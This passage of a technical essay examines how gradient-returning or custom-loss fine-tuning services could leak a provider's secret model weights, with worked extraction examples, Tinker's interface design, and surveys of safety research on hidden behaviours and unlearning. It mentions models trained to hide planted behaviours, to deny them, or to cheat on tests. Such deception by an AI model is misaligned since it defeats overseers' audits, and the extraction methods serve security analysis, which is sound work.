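B starts at 0, so this is WAᵀ. If the task loss is constant, one plain gradient step sets B to −ηλWAᵀ, and the user downloads B.

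If the user may set A, each row of A can pick out one column of W. For example, if W is the single row (0.8, −1.5, 0.3) and A = (0, 1, 0), then WAᵀ is −1.5, the second weight. With rank 16, each request returns 16 columns, so a matrix with 4,096 columns takes 4,096/16 = 256 requests. The same requests can cover every adapted matrix of that width in the model. The user can still recover W when the service chooses A, if the service draws a new random A for each request and returns it with B. After 256 requests, the user has 4,096 equations for the 4,096 unknowns in each row of W and can solve them, with some loss of accuracy. If every request starts from the same A, with B = 0, and stops after one step, the user learns only 16 linear combinations of the weights in each row.

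Exporting the merged matrix W + BA can disclose W even without a penalty. Hu and colleagues point out that anyone with the merged matrix can recover W by subtracting BA, and a user who trained the adapter may well have BA. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) studies a harder case, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct a base model from several merged models made from it.

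### Which settings should the provider fix?

If the server exports changes to the secret weights, the provider has to keep the weight decay term λθ out of them. Fixing λ at a common value such as 0.1 isn't enough, because a constant loss would still return −ηλθ and the user could guess λ. The safest setting is λ = 0. With AdamW, the provider could instead keep the decay on, add up the decay steps separately and leave them out of the export. In Adam with an L2 penalty, the penalty and the task gradient are combined in one ratio, so there is no separate term to remove. Other options that act on the size of the weights, such as a cap on their norm, need the same treatment. For adapters, the provider should limit penalties to A and B or their product, and should not export merged matrices.

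Once the returned change excludes the weight decay term λθ, users can choose the learning rate, ε and the number of steps without exposing the weights through weight decay. The remaining change comes from the task loss.

Users could still have a modified form of decay that pulls the weights towards their starting values θ₀ instead of zero. Its gradient, λ(θ − θ₀), is λ times the change in the weights so far, which the user receives anyway. This would allow research on how to keep a fine-tuned model close to the original, though it wouldn't reproduce ordinary weight decay.

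Researchers still study ordinary weight decay. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) concluded that in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, decay works mainly by keeping the weights small, which makes each training step larger relative to them. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023) found that decay can also keep language model training from diverging. At a learning rate of 0.001 in bfloat16, runs without decay diverged late in training for every random seed, while runs with decay did not. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* adjusts the decay for different layers.

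Researchers can do much of this work on models they train themselves. On a closed model, they could still vary λ and compare losses and test scores, provided the service didn't also return the weight changes. They couldn't compare how strongly the task and the decay pull each weight in opposite directions, because the decay's pull on a weight is the weight multiplied by a known constant, so returning it would disclose the weight.

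## Do parameter gradients of an ordinary loss also reveal weights?

A provider that bans losses on the parameters and keeps weight decay out of its replies stops users from downloading the weights in one request. But the gradient of an ordinary loss still depends on the weights, and for a very small model one reply is enough to calculate them. The three-parameter model from the introduction, h = max(0, u·x) and y = v·h + b, had the gradient (2, 12, 2) for u, v and b when the input was 2 and the right answer was t = 2. A user who knows the model's form and its loss, ½(y − t)², can work through that reply:

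- The derivative for b is y − t, so y − t = 2 and the output y is 4.
- The derivative for v is (y − t)·h, so h = 12/2 = 6.
- Since h = u·x, u = 6/2 = 3.
- The derivative for u is (y − t)·v·x = 4v, so v = 2/4 = 0.5.
- Since y = v·h + b, b = 4 − 3 = 1.

The only loss in the request was squared error, which almost any list of permitted losses would include. Larger models need many more requests, but the user still works out each layer's inputs and outputs, then solves for the weights.

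### How a gradient discloses a layer's input

A linear layer with weight matrix W and bias vector c maps an input vector x to the output z = Wx + c. We write δ for the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The weight Wᵢⱼ multiplies xⱼ and contributes only to zᵢ, so the derivative of the loss with respect to Wᵢⱼ is δᵢxⱼ. The gradient for the whole matrix is therefore the outer product δxᵀ. Each bias adds directly to one output, so the bias gradient is δ.

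Dividing a row of the weight gradient by the matching entry of the bias gradient therefore gives x, as long as that entry isn't zero. For example, if δ = (3, 6) and x = (1, 0), the weight gradient has the rows (3, 0) and (6, 0). Dividing the first by 3 or the second by 6 gives (1, 0).

*R-CONV* (Eltaras, Savino and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula and credits it to earlier work. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proves that an attacker can reconstruct any input to a fully connected layer analytically, whatever the rest of the network is. The division uses only gradients, so it works equally well without the weights.

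Without biases, the user learns x only up to scale. The rows (3, 0) and (6, 0) fit both δ = (3, 6) with x = (1, 0) and δ = (1.5, 3) with x = (2, 0).

### Solving for the weights

Suppose a first layer has no biases and the secret weights

W = [[2, −1], [0.5, 3]]

Its output z goes into a second layer, y = v·z + b, with v = (1, 2) and b = 0. The loss is ½y², the squared error for a right answer of 0. The user sends two inputs, one at a time, and finds z by dividing the gradient for v by the gradient for b:

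| Input x | Gradient for v | Gradient for b | Recovered z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | (6, 1.5) | 3 | (2, 0.5) |
| (0, 1) | (−5, 15) | 5 | (−1, 3) |

The input (1, 0) picks out the first column of W and (0, 1) picks out the second, so the two recovered outputs, placed side by side, form W.

Other inputs work too, as long as they are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. A layer with n inputs needs n of them, plus one more if it has unknown biases. *SEEK* (2022), an attack on cryptographic protocols for running a secret model, also recovers a layer's weights and biases by solving linear equations once the attacker knows the layer's inputs and outputs.

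The user can't directly choose the inputs to deeper layers. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) extracts networks from their outputs, and it recovers each entry of the first layer separately by using inputs like (1, 0) and (0, 1). For a later layer, it has to gather enough independent conditions before it can solve for the weights. With parameter gradients, a deep layer's gradient gives its input and the next layer's gradient gives its output, so the same set of replies can supply equations for every layer.

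Activation functions remove some of these equations. If a ReLU, the function max(0, ·), comes between the two layers above, the second input produces (0, 3) instead of (−1, 3), and the user learns only that the first entry of the original output wasn't positive, not its value. The input (2, 1) avoids this problem because both entries of its output, (3, 4), are positive. Subtracting (4, 1), which is twice the first output, leaves (−1, 3).

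This is much slower than asking for the squared norm. A hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters and layers 8,192 wide would need at least 8,192 one-input replies. At 140 gigabytes each, they would total about 1.1 petabytes and take 106 days to download at one gigabit per second, compared with 19 minutes for the squared norm. Limits on requests and bandwidth are therefore far more useful here. A provider could undo some of that protection by compressing its replies, because the outer product for an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 67 million entries but can be described with 16,384 numbers.

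### Which version of the model?

People who extract a model from its outputs can at best find one of many sets of weights that produce the same outputs. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer leaves the outputs unchanged, and so does multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026, *Extraction meets Distillation*).

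Parameter gradients remove both ambiguities, because their entries follow the order of the provider's own arrays and rescaling a neuron changes its gradient. In the three-parameter model, u = 6 and v = 0.25 give the same outputs as u = 3 and v = 0.5, but the returned gradient would be (1, 24, 2) instead of (2, 12, 2).

The layer widths that the arrays reveal also help an attacker. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) explains that an earlier method, which recovers and "peels off" one layer at a time, fails if the attacker doesn't know those widths.

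### What complicates this in a transformer?

Most language models are transformers, which apply the same weight matrices to every token in the prompt. Each matrix's gradient is therefore a sum of outer products, one per token, and dividing it by the bias gradient gives a mixture of the tokens' inputs.

*DAGER* (2024) shows that the summed gradient still reveals the space that the inputs span, if there are fewer tokens than the layer is wide and their δ vectors are linearly independent. For two tokens, this is the plane containing both input vectors. *DAGER* then finds the tokens by testing which embeddings lie in that space. A user without the weights can't run this test, because the embeddings are secret too.

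A one-token prompt avoids the sum, but its gradients reveal nothing about the query and key matrices in attention. These matrices determine how much each token counts when attention averages information from several tokens. A single token always counts for 100%, so the gradients for both matrices are zero. The user needs longer prompts to learn about them, which brings the sums back. If the service adds a start marker, even the shortest prompt has two tokens.

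Normalisation hides the lengths of vectors. A common version divides each vector by its root-mean-square size, so (2, 0.5) and (4, 1) both become about (1.37, 0.34). Many language models also leave out most biases, which likewise leaves the user with only directions. Extra inputs can recover some of the missing information. Suppose the user of the two-layer example knows only that the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) produce outputs in the directions (4, 1), (−1, 3) and (2, 7). The third input is the sum of the first two, so its output must be the sum of theirs. Up to a common factor, the only combination that fits is (4, 1) + 2·(−1, 3) = (2, 7). The columns of W are therefore (4, 1) and (−2, 6) up to that factor, which here is 2. Real transformers add each block's output to a running total before they normalise it, so their equations have more unknowns.

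The last layer, which turns the final hidden state h into token scores, is easier, even without biases. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) proves a formula showing that the rows of this layer's gradient record the hidden states that preceded each token. When the loss covers a single prediction, the row for the correct token is −(1 − p)h, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If h = (4, −2) and p = 0.5, the row is (−2, 1). The usual loss is −log p, so a user who sees the loss value can calculate p and divide the row by −(1 − p) to recover h.

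The other rows are also multiples of h, scaled by the other tokens' probabilities. With enough varied prompts, the user can solve for the layer's weights, except for the same unknown vector added to every row, which doesn't affect the probabilities. The output-based attack by Carlini, Cooper and colleagues left a wider range of possible matrices.

Rounding is a problem when the inputs are nearly linearly dependent. If the user of the two-layer example sent (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), the outputs would be (2, 0.5) and (1.99, 0.53). In bfloat16, the second output rounds to (1.9922, 0.53125). Subtracting the first output from this and dividing by 0.01 gives (−0.78, 3.13) for the second column of W, which is really (−1, 3).

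Biswas and colleagues show the same effect in a related method. They prove that the error in a weight direction is at most twice the combined error from the measurements and earlier layers, divided by a number that shrinks as the equations become redundant. Parameter gradients have an advantage over this method because they let the user measure each layer's input and output separately, so an error in one layer need not carry over to the next.

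### Does batching hide the weights?

The gradient from a batch of one exposes a single example's layer inputs, up to scale if there are no biases. Averaging over many different examples mixes these inputs, as a long prompt does, so a minimum batch size can help, but only if the provider chooses the data or checks that the examples differ. Otherwise, a user facing a 1,000-example minimum could send 1,000 copies of one example, and the average gradient would be that example's gradient. They could also set the token weights to zero for all but one example.

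Even a varied batch can leave an equation that involves only the weights and the reply. In the three-parameter model, raising u by a small percentage and lowering v by the same percentage leaves the output almost unchanged, so the effects on the loss must cancel. This means that

u·(∂L/∂u) = v·(∂L/∂v)

The equation holds for each example's gradient, so it also holds for the summed gradient of a batch. If we add a second example, x = 1 with the right answer 1, to the original one, the summed gradient is (2.75, 16.5, 3.5). The equation becomes 2.75u = 16.5v, so u is six times v, which is correct. A batch of a million examples would give the same ratio.

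A ReLU neuron with many incoming and outgoing weights gives one such equation per reply. With enough varied replies, a user could in principle determine all of the neuron's weights up to a common factor. The same argument applies to any transformer weights that can be rescaled against each other without changing the output. Rounding might make the equations useless in a large model, and a short literature search found no test of this. Even so, the algebra means a provider can't assume large batches are safe.

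Returning only the result of many training steps gives a different kind of protection. *SoK* (2024), a survey of gradient leakage, notes that researchers often assume the attacker sees one raw gradient from one batch, whereas in practice participants send updates from several passes over their data. Each step changes the model, so the combined update mixes gradients computed at different weights. The provider must set the number of steps, because a user who could choose a single step would get the raw gradient back.

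### What have experiments recovered?

Most research on leaks from gradients is about the reverse problem, called gradient inversion, in which the attacker knows the weights and wants someone's private data. The method of Zhu and colleagues starts with random dummy data, computes its gradient on the model, and adjusts the data until that gradient matches the one the victim sent. Computing the dummy gradient each time requires the weights. *R-CONV* also requires them when it multiplies δ by the weights to step back to earlier layers. If the weights are the unknown, an attacker can solve the same equation for them, as in the calculation of v at the start of this section.

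Gradient inversion now works on language models:

- *DAGER* recovered text almost perfectly from batches of up to 128 sequences.
- *MineGrad* (2026) attacked the gradients of LoRA adapters and recovered 98% to 99.8% of tokens at a batch size of 8, depending on the dataset, and 42% to 52% at a batch size of 64.
- Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, still recovered meaningful text at a batch size of 128.
- Shrikanth and colleagues recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from gradients that combined up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden width. They subtracted the gradient of each sentence they had found and searched the remainder for more.

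*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of rounding the gradients by storing them in bfloat16. *DAGER*'s word-overlap score fell to zero, but the score for *TIGER*'s own method, which uses the same structure less rigidly, fell only from 99.1% to 94.5% on a text-generating model.

These results show that the outer-product structure survives in real transformers, despite rounding and fairly large batches, but finding weights may be harder than finding text. A text attack can correct a small error by choosing the closest token in the vocabulary, while a weight can take far more values. The attackers also used the weights to check their guesses, which someone trying to find the weights couldn't do.

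A short search of the literature found no experiment, at any scale, that recovers hidden weights from parameter gradients. This gap is surprising because *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* calls parameter reconstruction the main approach in "direct gradient theft". One likely reason for the gap is that participants in federated learning, the usual setting, already have the weights.

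The closest experiment the search found used activation gradients. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, studied a system in which users run a model's first layers and a server keeps the rest secret, returning only the gradient at the boundary. With 100,000 gradient requests and none of the original training data, they trained substitutes for the secret layers of an 11-layer image classifier with 91.9% accuracy. Their three methods gave these results:

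| Secret layers | Accuracy with the substitute |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 91.6% to 92.0% |
| 5 | 80.3% to 84.9% |
| 8 | 12.5% to 35.5% |

The failure at eight layers is weak evidence about parameter gradients, which contain separate measurements for every secret layer. Activation gradients and input gradients cover only the boundary. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that an algorithm can learn a two-layer ReLU network from input gradients.

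Biswas and colleagues had more access and still recovered only part of their networks. Their software could read gradients, hidden activations and the true weights of earlier layers. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest synthetic network, it found 51 to 57 neurons with leaky ReLU, which lets negative values through at a reduced size, and none with ordinary ReLU. But their method looks for points where the predicted label changes, rather than solving equations from parameter gradients.

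On their two smallest networks, the reconstructed models agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of test inputs. Biswas and colleagues warn that such agreement doesn't prove anyone has recovered the weights, so an experiment on parameter gradients would have to compare the weights themselves.

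## Which research needs gradients or custom losses?

To close these leaks, a provider has to refuse some requests, and each refusal stops some research. Bucknall and Trager's 2023 study is still the main one on what safety researchers need. They recorded which forms of model access 66 AI safety papers had used, then interviewed 12 researchers. Thirty of the papers came from five AI companies and laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 36 cited those.

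| Research area | Papers | Most important access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment (making models do what users want) | 19 | Fine-tuning of every kind, including with custom losses; related models of different sizes; details of the model |
| Evaluation (measuring abilities and safety) | 15 | Sampling many outputs; related models; fine-tuning for some questions |
| Interpretability (explaining how models work inside) | 25 | Reading and changing weights and activations |
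| Robustness (resisting attacks and unfamiliar inputs) | 7 | Fine-tuning of every kind; parameter gradients |

Almost 75% of the alignment papers fine-tuned a model. In discussing their results, Bucknall and Trager name parameter gradients as a main need only for robustness research. That finding comes from seven papers, and none of the 12 interviewees worked mainly on robustness. The interpretability papers slightly favoured activations over other internals, and one interviewee said that "all the techniques are based on activations".

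The study also doesn't separate the kinds of gradient that matter here. Bucknall and Trager define gradient access as seeing the gradient of a loss with respect to the weights, but two of their three example papers are about feature visualisation and attribution patching. Feature visualisation uses input gradients to search for an input that strongly activates part of a model, and attribution patching uses activation gradients. A count of papers that "inspect gradients" would therefore overstate how many need the kind that discloses most about the weights.

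However, published papers are a poor guide to research that nobody had the access to do. In August 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered neither gradients nor custom losses through their APIs. None of the alignment or interpretability papers relied on an API alone. Seven interviewees said that access influenced which projects they took on. One wanted to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on OpenAI's models, but the API offered only supervised fine-tuning.

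### Can researchers study a model without seeing its numbers?

Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about this. One thought researchers understood some internal representations well enough to study them "in an abstract way", citing causal tracing, which alters internal values to find out where a model processes a fact. The researcher would learn which places matter without seeing the values. Another objected that any such interface would reveal a lot about the architecture, such as the number and sizes of the layers.

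Interviewees were similarly split on model editing, which changes weights to correct a particular answer. One researcher's team had never needed to read the weights. An interface could take a question, the current answer, the desired answer and an optimisation algorithm, and apply the algorithm to chosen parts of the model. But another interviewee said that testing how a model stores memories requires passing gradients through its layers, and that some of the necessary access amounts to "exposing the weights".

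The disagreement is partly about what the developer wants to hide. A developer that wants to hide only the weights can let researchers switch off a layer or train a classifier on its activations without showing them any values, and Bucknall and Trager note that both are possible. It can offer much less if it also wants to hide the architecture.

### What has changed since 2023?

Researchers now use interpretability methods on fairly large models, although several interviewees thought the methods were too immature for the largest ones or too expensive to run on them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses several of these methods to look for hidden behaviours in a model with 70 billion parameters. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) trains lie detectors on the activations of four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

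Most of this work still uses activations, as does most interpretability research, according to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025). That paper argues for studying the weights directly, and a small line of research has begun to do so. Custom losses have become easier to use because services such as Tinker accept losses defined on log-probabilities. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to the internals of companies' most advanced models as "currently highly limited".

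### What does each method use?

The table sorts some current methods by the gradient or loss they depend on.

| Needs | Method | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input gradients | Saliency | Scores each token of a prompt by how much a small change to it would affect the answer |
| Input gradients | Gradient-guided prompt search | Uses the gradient to shortlist changes to a prompt, then tests them |
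| Activation gradients | Attribution patching | Estimates how the answer would change if an internal value came from a different prompt |
| Activation gradients | Latent adversarial training | Finds changes to internal values that cause bad behaviour, then trains the model to resist them |
| Parameter gradients | Influence functions | Estimate how much each training example contributed to an answer |
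| Weights, sometimes with gradients | Parameter decomposition | Splits the weights into components, of which the model needs only a few for any one input |
| Output-only loss | Preference optimisation | Makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones |
| Loss on activations | Random misdirection for unlearning | Pushes the model's internal response to hazardous text in a random direction |
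| Loss on weights | Regularisation | Penalises large weights, or weights that move far from their starting values |

Attribution patching is popular because it saves computation. In the three-parameter model from the introduction, the input 2 gave h = 6 and a loss gradient of 1 with respect to h. The input 2.1 gives h = 6.3. Replacing 6 with 6.3 in the first run should raise the loss by about 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and the true rise is 0.311. In a large model, one backward pass provides the gradient for every activation, so a researcher can screen thousands of them without rerunning the model for each.

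Influence functions compare whole parameter gradients. In the same model, the example with input 2 and right answer 2 has the gradient (2, 12, 2), and the example with input 1 and right answer 1 has the gradient (0.75, 4.5, 1.5). Their inner product is 1.5 + 54 + 3 = 58.5, so a training step on the second example with a step size of 0.001 should reduce the loss on the first by about 0.0585. The actual reduction is 0.058. Full influence functions also correct for the curvature of the loss, to estimate the effect of leaving an example out of training. The researcher gets one number per training example, although each gradient used to compute it has as many entries as the model has parameters.

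Parameter decomposition is much harder to reconcile with secret weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced one version, which treats all the weights as one long vector and looks for components that correspond to separate mechanisms. It used gradients to estimate which components mattered for a given input, then ran the model with only those and trained them to reproduce the original model's output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) continues the approach with a method that relies on removing components (ablation). As *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) explains, the components have to add up to the original weights, so anyone who downloaded a complete set could reconstruct the model. A service therefore can't return a full decomposition and keep the weights secret.

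*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* mentions one variant that avoids the weights, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which learns its components by reconstructing the gradients of individual examples. But parameter gradients for single examples are also the most useful kind for someone trying to solve for the weights layer by layer.

Custom losses are a separate need. Preference optimisation usually requires only the log-probabilities of the answers under the model in training and under a frozen copy. Sheshadri and colleagues used one such method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from good and bad examples that don't have to be paired, to train models not to admit their hidden behaviours. These models confessed less often than models trained only to imitate good examples, so the choice of loss affected the result.

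An interface that accepts only a separate loss for each example would rule out some losses that use only the model's outputs. For example, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different amounts of unfairness by adding the squared gap between two groups' average predictions to the loss. Computing that gap requires combining the outputs for many examples.

People who write custom losses usually want the trained model, not the gradients. Influence functions need the gradients but work with an ordinary loss. The squared-norm request is possible when an interface both accepts a loss on the weights and returns parameter gradients. Of the methods in the table, only parameter decomposition has much use for both, and its users need the weights anyway.

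### Does deeper access improve evaluations?

The best evidence that it does comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight "unlearning" methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in an open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and saved eight versions from each method, which made 65 models with one public model added. They then tried to bring the knowledge back in 11 ways. Five changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model, two by altering embeddings or activations and four by altering weights.

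They measured success with a multiple-choice test on which the original model scored 70% and guessing would score about 25%. These are the results for the best version from four of the methods:

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
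| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed almost all the knowledge, although most of it was still recoverable. Tamper attack resistance was more robust, but it also left the model less able to write fluently. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a UK AI Security Institute prompt attack, kept private from most of the team, on 60 of them.

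Some of the gain may come from new knowledge the model learned from the biology texts during fine-tuning, rather than from uncovering what it already knew. But for six of the eight methods, a single training step raised scores by more than 25 percentage points, which would be a lot to learn at once. A more serious limitation is that every model came from the same 8-billion-parameter original.

Two of the five prompt attacks were guided by gradients, so an evaluator without access to internals would at best have matched the results in the prompt column. However, the most effective attacks used fine-tuning, which a developer can run on its own servers with an ordinary loss, returning only the model's answers. Charnock and colleagues cite Che and colleagues as evidence that access to a model's internal state, such as its activations, makes testing more effective, but an evaluator could use those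 attacks without seeing that state.

The attacks on embeddings and activations, which do need gradients, tended to work better on models that were also vulnerable to prompt attacks, so they could help predict weaknesses that nobody had found yet. But the same was true of pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text. When Che and colleagues predicted the success of the worst prompt attack from four other attacks, allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

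The experiment also roughly indicates how much a ban on activation losses might weaken unlearning. Che and colleagues scored each unlearning method from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model is reduced to guessing about biology and loses no other ability. Representation rerouting, which uses a loss on activations, scored 0.96, and erasure of language memory, which works on the model's output probabilities, scored 0.95. However, the best prompt attack recovered more biology knowledge after erasure of language memory, reaching 38% compared with 28% after representation rerouting.

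Sheshadri and colleagues found much less benefit from internal access. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in each of 56 models and had an AI agent investigate. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The three best tools were all black-box. Tools that read or altered activations helped on some models, but one that steered the target towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

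None of those tools used gradients, and the result depends partly on the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which often had good evidence but failed to use it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool pointed to features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. A better investigator might get more from the same access.

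Black-box methods also depend on how much a model's outputs reveal. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent looked for biases that researchers had planted in models for clinical tasks. Its success with black-box methods correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. Internal access would presumably matter more for a model whose reasoning didn't mention the bias.

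Goyal and colleagues measured how much access to a model's hidden layers improves lie detection, while also varying the amount of data and the size of the detector. They scored detectors by the chance that a random lie gets a higher suspicion score than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and the activations of one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less. On kinds of lie that the detectors hadn't seen in training, they scored only 0.67 even with full access.

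More access made little difference to estimates of a classifier's unfairness, which depend on its outputs. It mattered most for catching a developer who secretly answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The detector could only guess when it had just the predicted label, but it did better with the raw score or with some of the hidden layers.

None of these studies isolated the benefit of returned gradients. Goyal and colleagues' method would suit this question well, because they designed it so that other researchers could add further kinds of access. Someone with an open model could run the same audit with input gradients, then activation gradients, then parameter gradients, and measure how much each one added.

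## How can an interface restrict the loss, and what does that cost?

A provider can keep the squared norm out of a loss by limiting what the loss may refer to. The main options, from strictest to loosest, are:

| The user may choose | What the loss can't refer to | A method that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A named loss from a menu | Anything outside the listed formulas | Training on example answers |
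| Any function of the model's outputs | Activations and weights | Preference optimisation |
| Any function of outputs and activations | Weights | Random misdirection for unlearning |

All three rules stop a user from writing ½‖θ‖² directly. But under the loosest rule, a user can still write a loss on activations that equals the squared norm of a layer's weights.

### What does a menu keep out?

Thinking Machines lists three built-in losses for Tinker. The simplest is weighted cross-entropy, −Σ wᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token and wᵢ is that token's weight in the loss. The other two are for reinforcement learning. One is −Σ (pᵢ/qᵢ)Aᵢ, where qᵢ is the token's probability when the model wrote the answer, and Aᵢ is a score the user supplies, positive for tokens to encourage and negative for tokens to discourage. The other, PPO, also limits how much a token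 can gain once pᵢ/qᵢ leaves the range 0.8 to 1.2.

Users of the menu can't change that range, although researchers do vary it. Fireworks AI's *Loss Functions*, the guide to a similar training service, describes one method with the same range, one with an upper limit of 1.28, and one that keeps the ratio between 0.9997 and 1.0004. A researcher who wanted to study any other range would need a custom loss.

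But a menu of losses can restrict users less than it appears to. Tinker's documentation describes the token weights wᵢ as 0 or 1, yet the field accepts decimals. The derivative of the weighted cross-entropy with respect to log pᵢ is −wᵢ, so a user who can enter any number can set that derivative to any value. A loss on log-probabilities affects the model only through these derivatives. A user who can also see the log-probabilities can therefore reproduce the gradient of any such loss, even if weighted cross-entropy is the only loss on the menu. To make the menu a real restriction, a provider has to limit the numbers users can enter as well as the loss formulas they can choose.

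### How does Tinker compute a custom loss?

Tinker's custom losses use exactly this freedom:

1. The user submits examples. The server runs the model and sends back the log-probability of each target token.
2. The user's own computer applies the user's loss function to those log-probabilities.
3. The same computer calculates the derivative of the loss with respect to each log-probability and sends these numbers to the server.
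4. The server runs the model again with a weighted cross-entropy loss and backpropagates. As Tinkex documents in its version, each token's weight is minus the derivative the user sent.

Suppose a researcher wants the model to prefer one single-token answer to another. If ℓ₁ is the log-probability of the better answer and ℓ₂ that of the worse one, the Bradley-Terry loss, a standard choice for such comparisons, is −log σ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) turns a difference into a probability.

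If the server returns ℓ₁ = −2 and ℓ₂ = −1, the model scores the wrong answer higher and the loss is 1.313. Its derivatives are −0.731 with respect to ℓ₁ and 0.731 with respect to ℓ₂. The user sends those two numbers, and the server uses the substitute loss −0.731ℓ₁ + 0.731ℓ₂. Its value is 0.731 instead of 1.313, but training uses only the gradient, which is the same for both losses here.

The two gradients are equal by the chain rule. A parameter θⱼ affects the real loss L only by changing the log-probabilities, so

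∂L/∂θⱼ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂ℓᵢ)(∂ℓᵢ/∂θⱼ)

Write gᵢ for the derivative ∂L/∂ℓᵢ that the user sends. The server treats it as a constant, so the substitute loss S = Σ gᵢℓᵢ has the derivative

∂S/∂θⱼ = Σᵢ gᵢ(∂ℓᵢ/∂θⱼ)

which is the same sum. If ℓ₁ rises at a rate of 0.5 as some parameter increases and ℓ₂ falls at a rate of 0.25, both formulas give −0.731 × 0.5 − 0.731 × 0.25 = −0.548.

This holds only at the current weights. Each training step changes the log-probabilities, so the user has to calculate new derivatives. The second derivatives of L and S also differ, because S is linear in the log-probabilities and L usually isn't, so a researcher who needs the curvature of a custom loss can't get it from S.

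According to Thinking Machines, the extra forward pass raises the computation to 1.5 times that of a built-in loss, and a step can take up to three times as long because of how the service schedules work. Fireworks AI gives the same two figures for its own version. The factor of 1.5 makes sense if the forward and backward passes take about the same computation, since the extra pass then turns two units of work into three. In ordinary full training, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so the increase would be only a third. Low-rank adapters probably explain the difference, because the server can skip computing gradients for the frozen weights.

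The messages are small. For 1,000 target tokens, the server sends 1,000 log-probabilities and the user returns 1,000 derivatives.

### Why can't the user add a squared-norm term?

According to *TrainingClient*, Thinking Machines' reference page for the software that users run, custom losses currently support only log-probabilities as input, so the loss function never receives θ. A user could add half the sum of squares of some other list of numbers to the loss, but that term's derivative with respect to every log-probability is zero, so it would not change the message to the server.

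Rewriting the client software wouldn't help either. The user could send different numbers, but only one per target token, and the server would still compute a combination of the log-probabilities' gradients. With enough tokens, some combination may equal θ, but the user would have to know θ already to choose the right coefficients.

The server also never runs the user's code, so the provider doesn't have to check whether the code is safe, only that it has received a list of numbers of the right length.

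### Was the design meant to keep weights secret?

Thinking Machines doesn't seem to have chosen low-rank adapters for Tinker to keep weights secret. When Tinker launched in 2025, it trained open-weight models, which anyone can download. The company said then that it used the adapters so that many training runs could share the same computers, which lowers costs, and it didn't mention hiding weights. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) says the service began with 14 models from the Qwen and Llama families and has since added more than 20, including the company's own Inkling, which is also open-weight.

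There has been at least one exception, a model that Tinker served while its weights were still secret. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced on 5 November that the new model, with 594 billion parameters, would first be available through Tinker with closed weights. The company intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) had already named hosted fine-tuning in July as one possible stage before a full release.

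Outsiders saw the security benefit from the start. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control and security* recommended that AI companies build similar services for their own staff. Its author guessed that about 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at leading developers do so with scripts on machines that can read the weights. These researchers could save a copy of the weights and move it elsewhere in pieces. With an interface like Tinker's, they could run most kinds of training without access to the weights. Redwood had early access to Tinker and was one of the users named at its launch, so it isn't entirely independent, but anyone can check its argument, which rests on the interface's design.

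### What changes if the loss can use activations?

Take a layer with weight matrix W and input x, and let the loss be half the squared length of its output, L = ½‖Wx‖². The derivative with respect to each output is that output itself, and the gradient for W is the outer product

(Wx)xᵀ

A user who knows x can divide it out and read Wx. For the matrix from the two-layer example, W = [[2, −1], [0.5, 3]]:

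| Input x | Gradient for W |
| --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | [[2, 0], [0.5, 0]] |
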